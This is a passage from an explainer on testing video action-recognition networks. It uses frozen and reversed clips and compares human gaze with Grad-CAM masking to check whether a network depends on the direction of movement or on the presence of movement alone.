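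| Action | Original | Frozen | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the camera upwards | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Moving something up | 0.804 | 0.016 | 0.667 |
| Clapping | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.999 |

The network needed movement in all three clips. The direction of movement affected its answer for the camera turn but hardly at all for clapping, which looks much the same backwards. In the clip of something moving up, the score stayed high when the clip was played backwards, so the network seems to have relied more on the presence of movement than on its direction.

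Reversal is a fair test only if the reversed clip looks natural. *Retro-Actions* (2019), which trains networks to recognise an action, such as closing, from reversed clips of its opposite, checked this with online workers. The workers saw a clip forwards and backwards and chose the better example of an action. They preferred the forward version most strongly for "pretending to throw something", where the uneven movement made the reversal noticeable.

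### A test for one clip

For the clip of the closing door, an analyst can extend the test with moving covers to human viewers. One version covers the area where people look, another covers the warmest part of the Grad-CAM map, and others cover control areas of the same size, about as close to the centre and with about as much movement. The analyst then gives every version to the network and to new viewers, each of whom sees only one. For an area $R$, the effect is

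$$E_R = \text{accuracy with a control area covered} - \text{accuracy with } R \text{ covered}.$$

The analyst should calculate this separately for people and the network, over many clips. If covering the gazed area lowers performance more than covering a control area does, for both people and the network, both need something in that area. If it does so only for people, the network can find the answer elsewhere. If covering the Grad-CAM area lowers the network's performance no more than covering a control area does, either the heatmap is wrong or the network can use other evidence. Showing only the Grad-CAM area can help distinguish these explanations, because it tests whether that area is enough to answer correctly.

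To test whether the network uses the direction of movement, the analyst also has to reverse the clip, because covering the hand cannot show this. Viewers should change their answer from "closing" to "opening". If the network's prediction changes too, the network uses the order of the frames. If it still predicts "closing", it is not using the information that decides the label, even if its heatmap matches the viewers' gaze in every frame.
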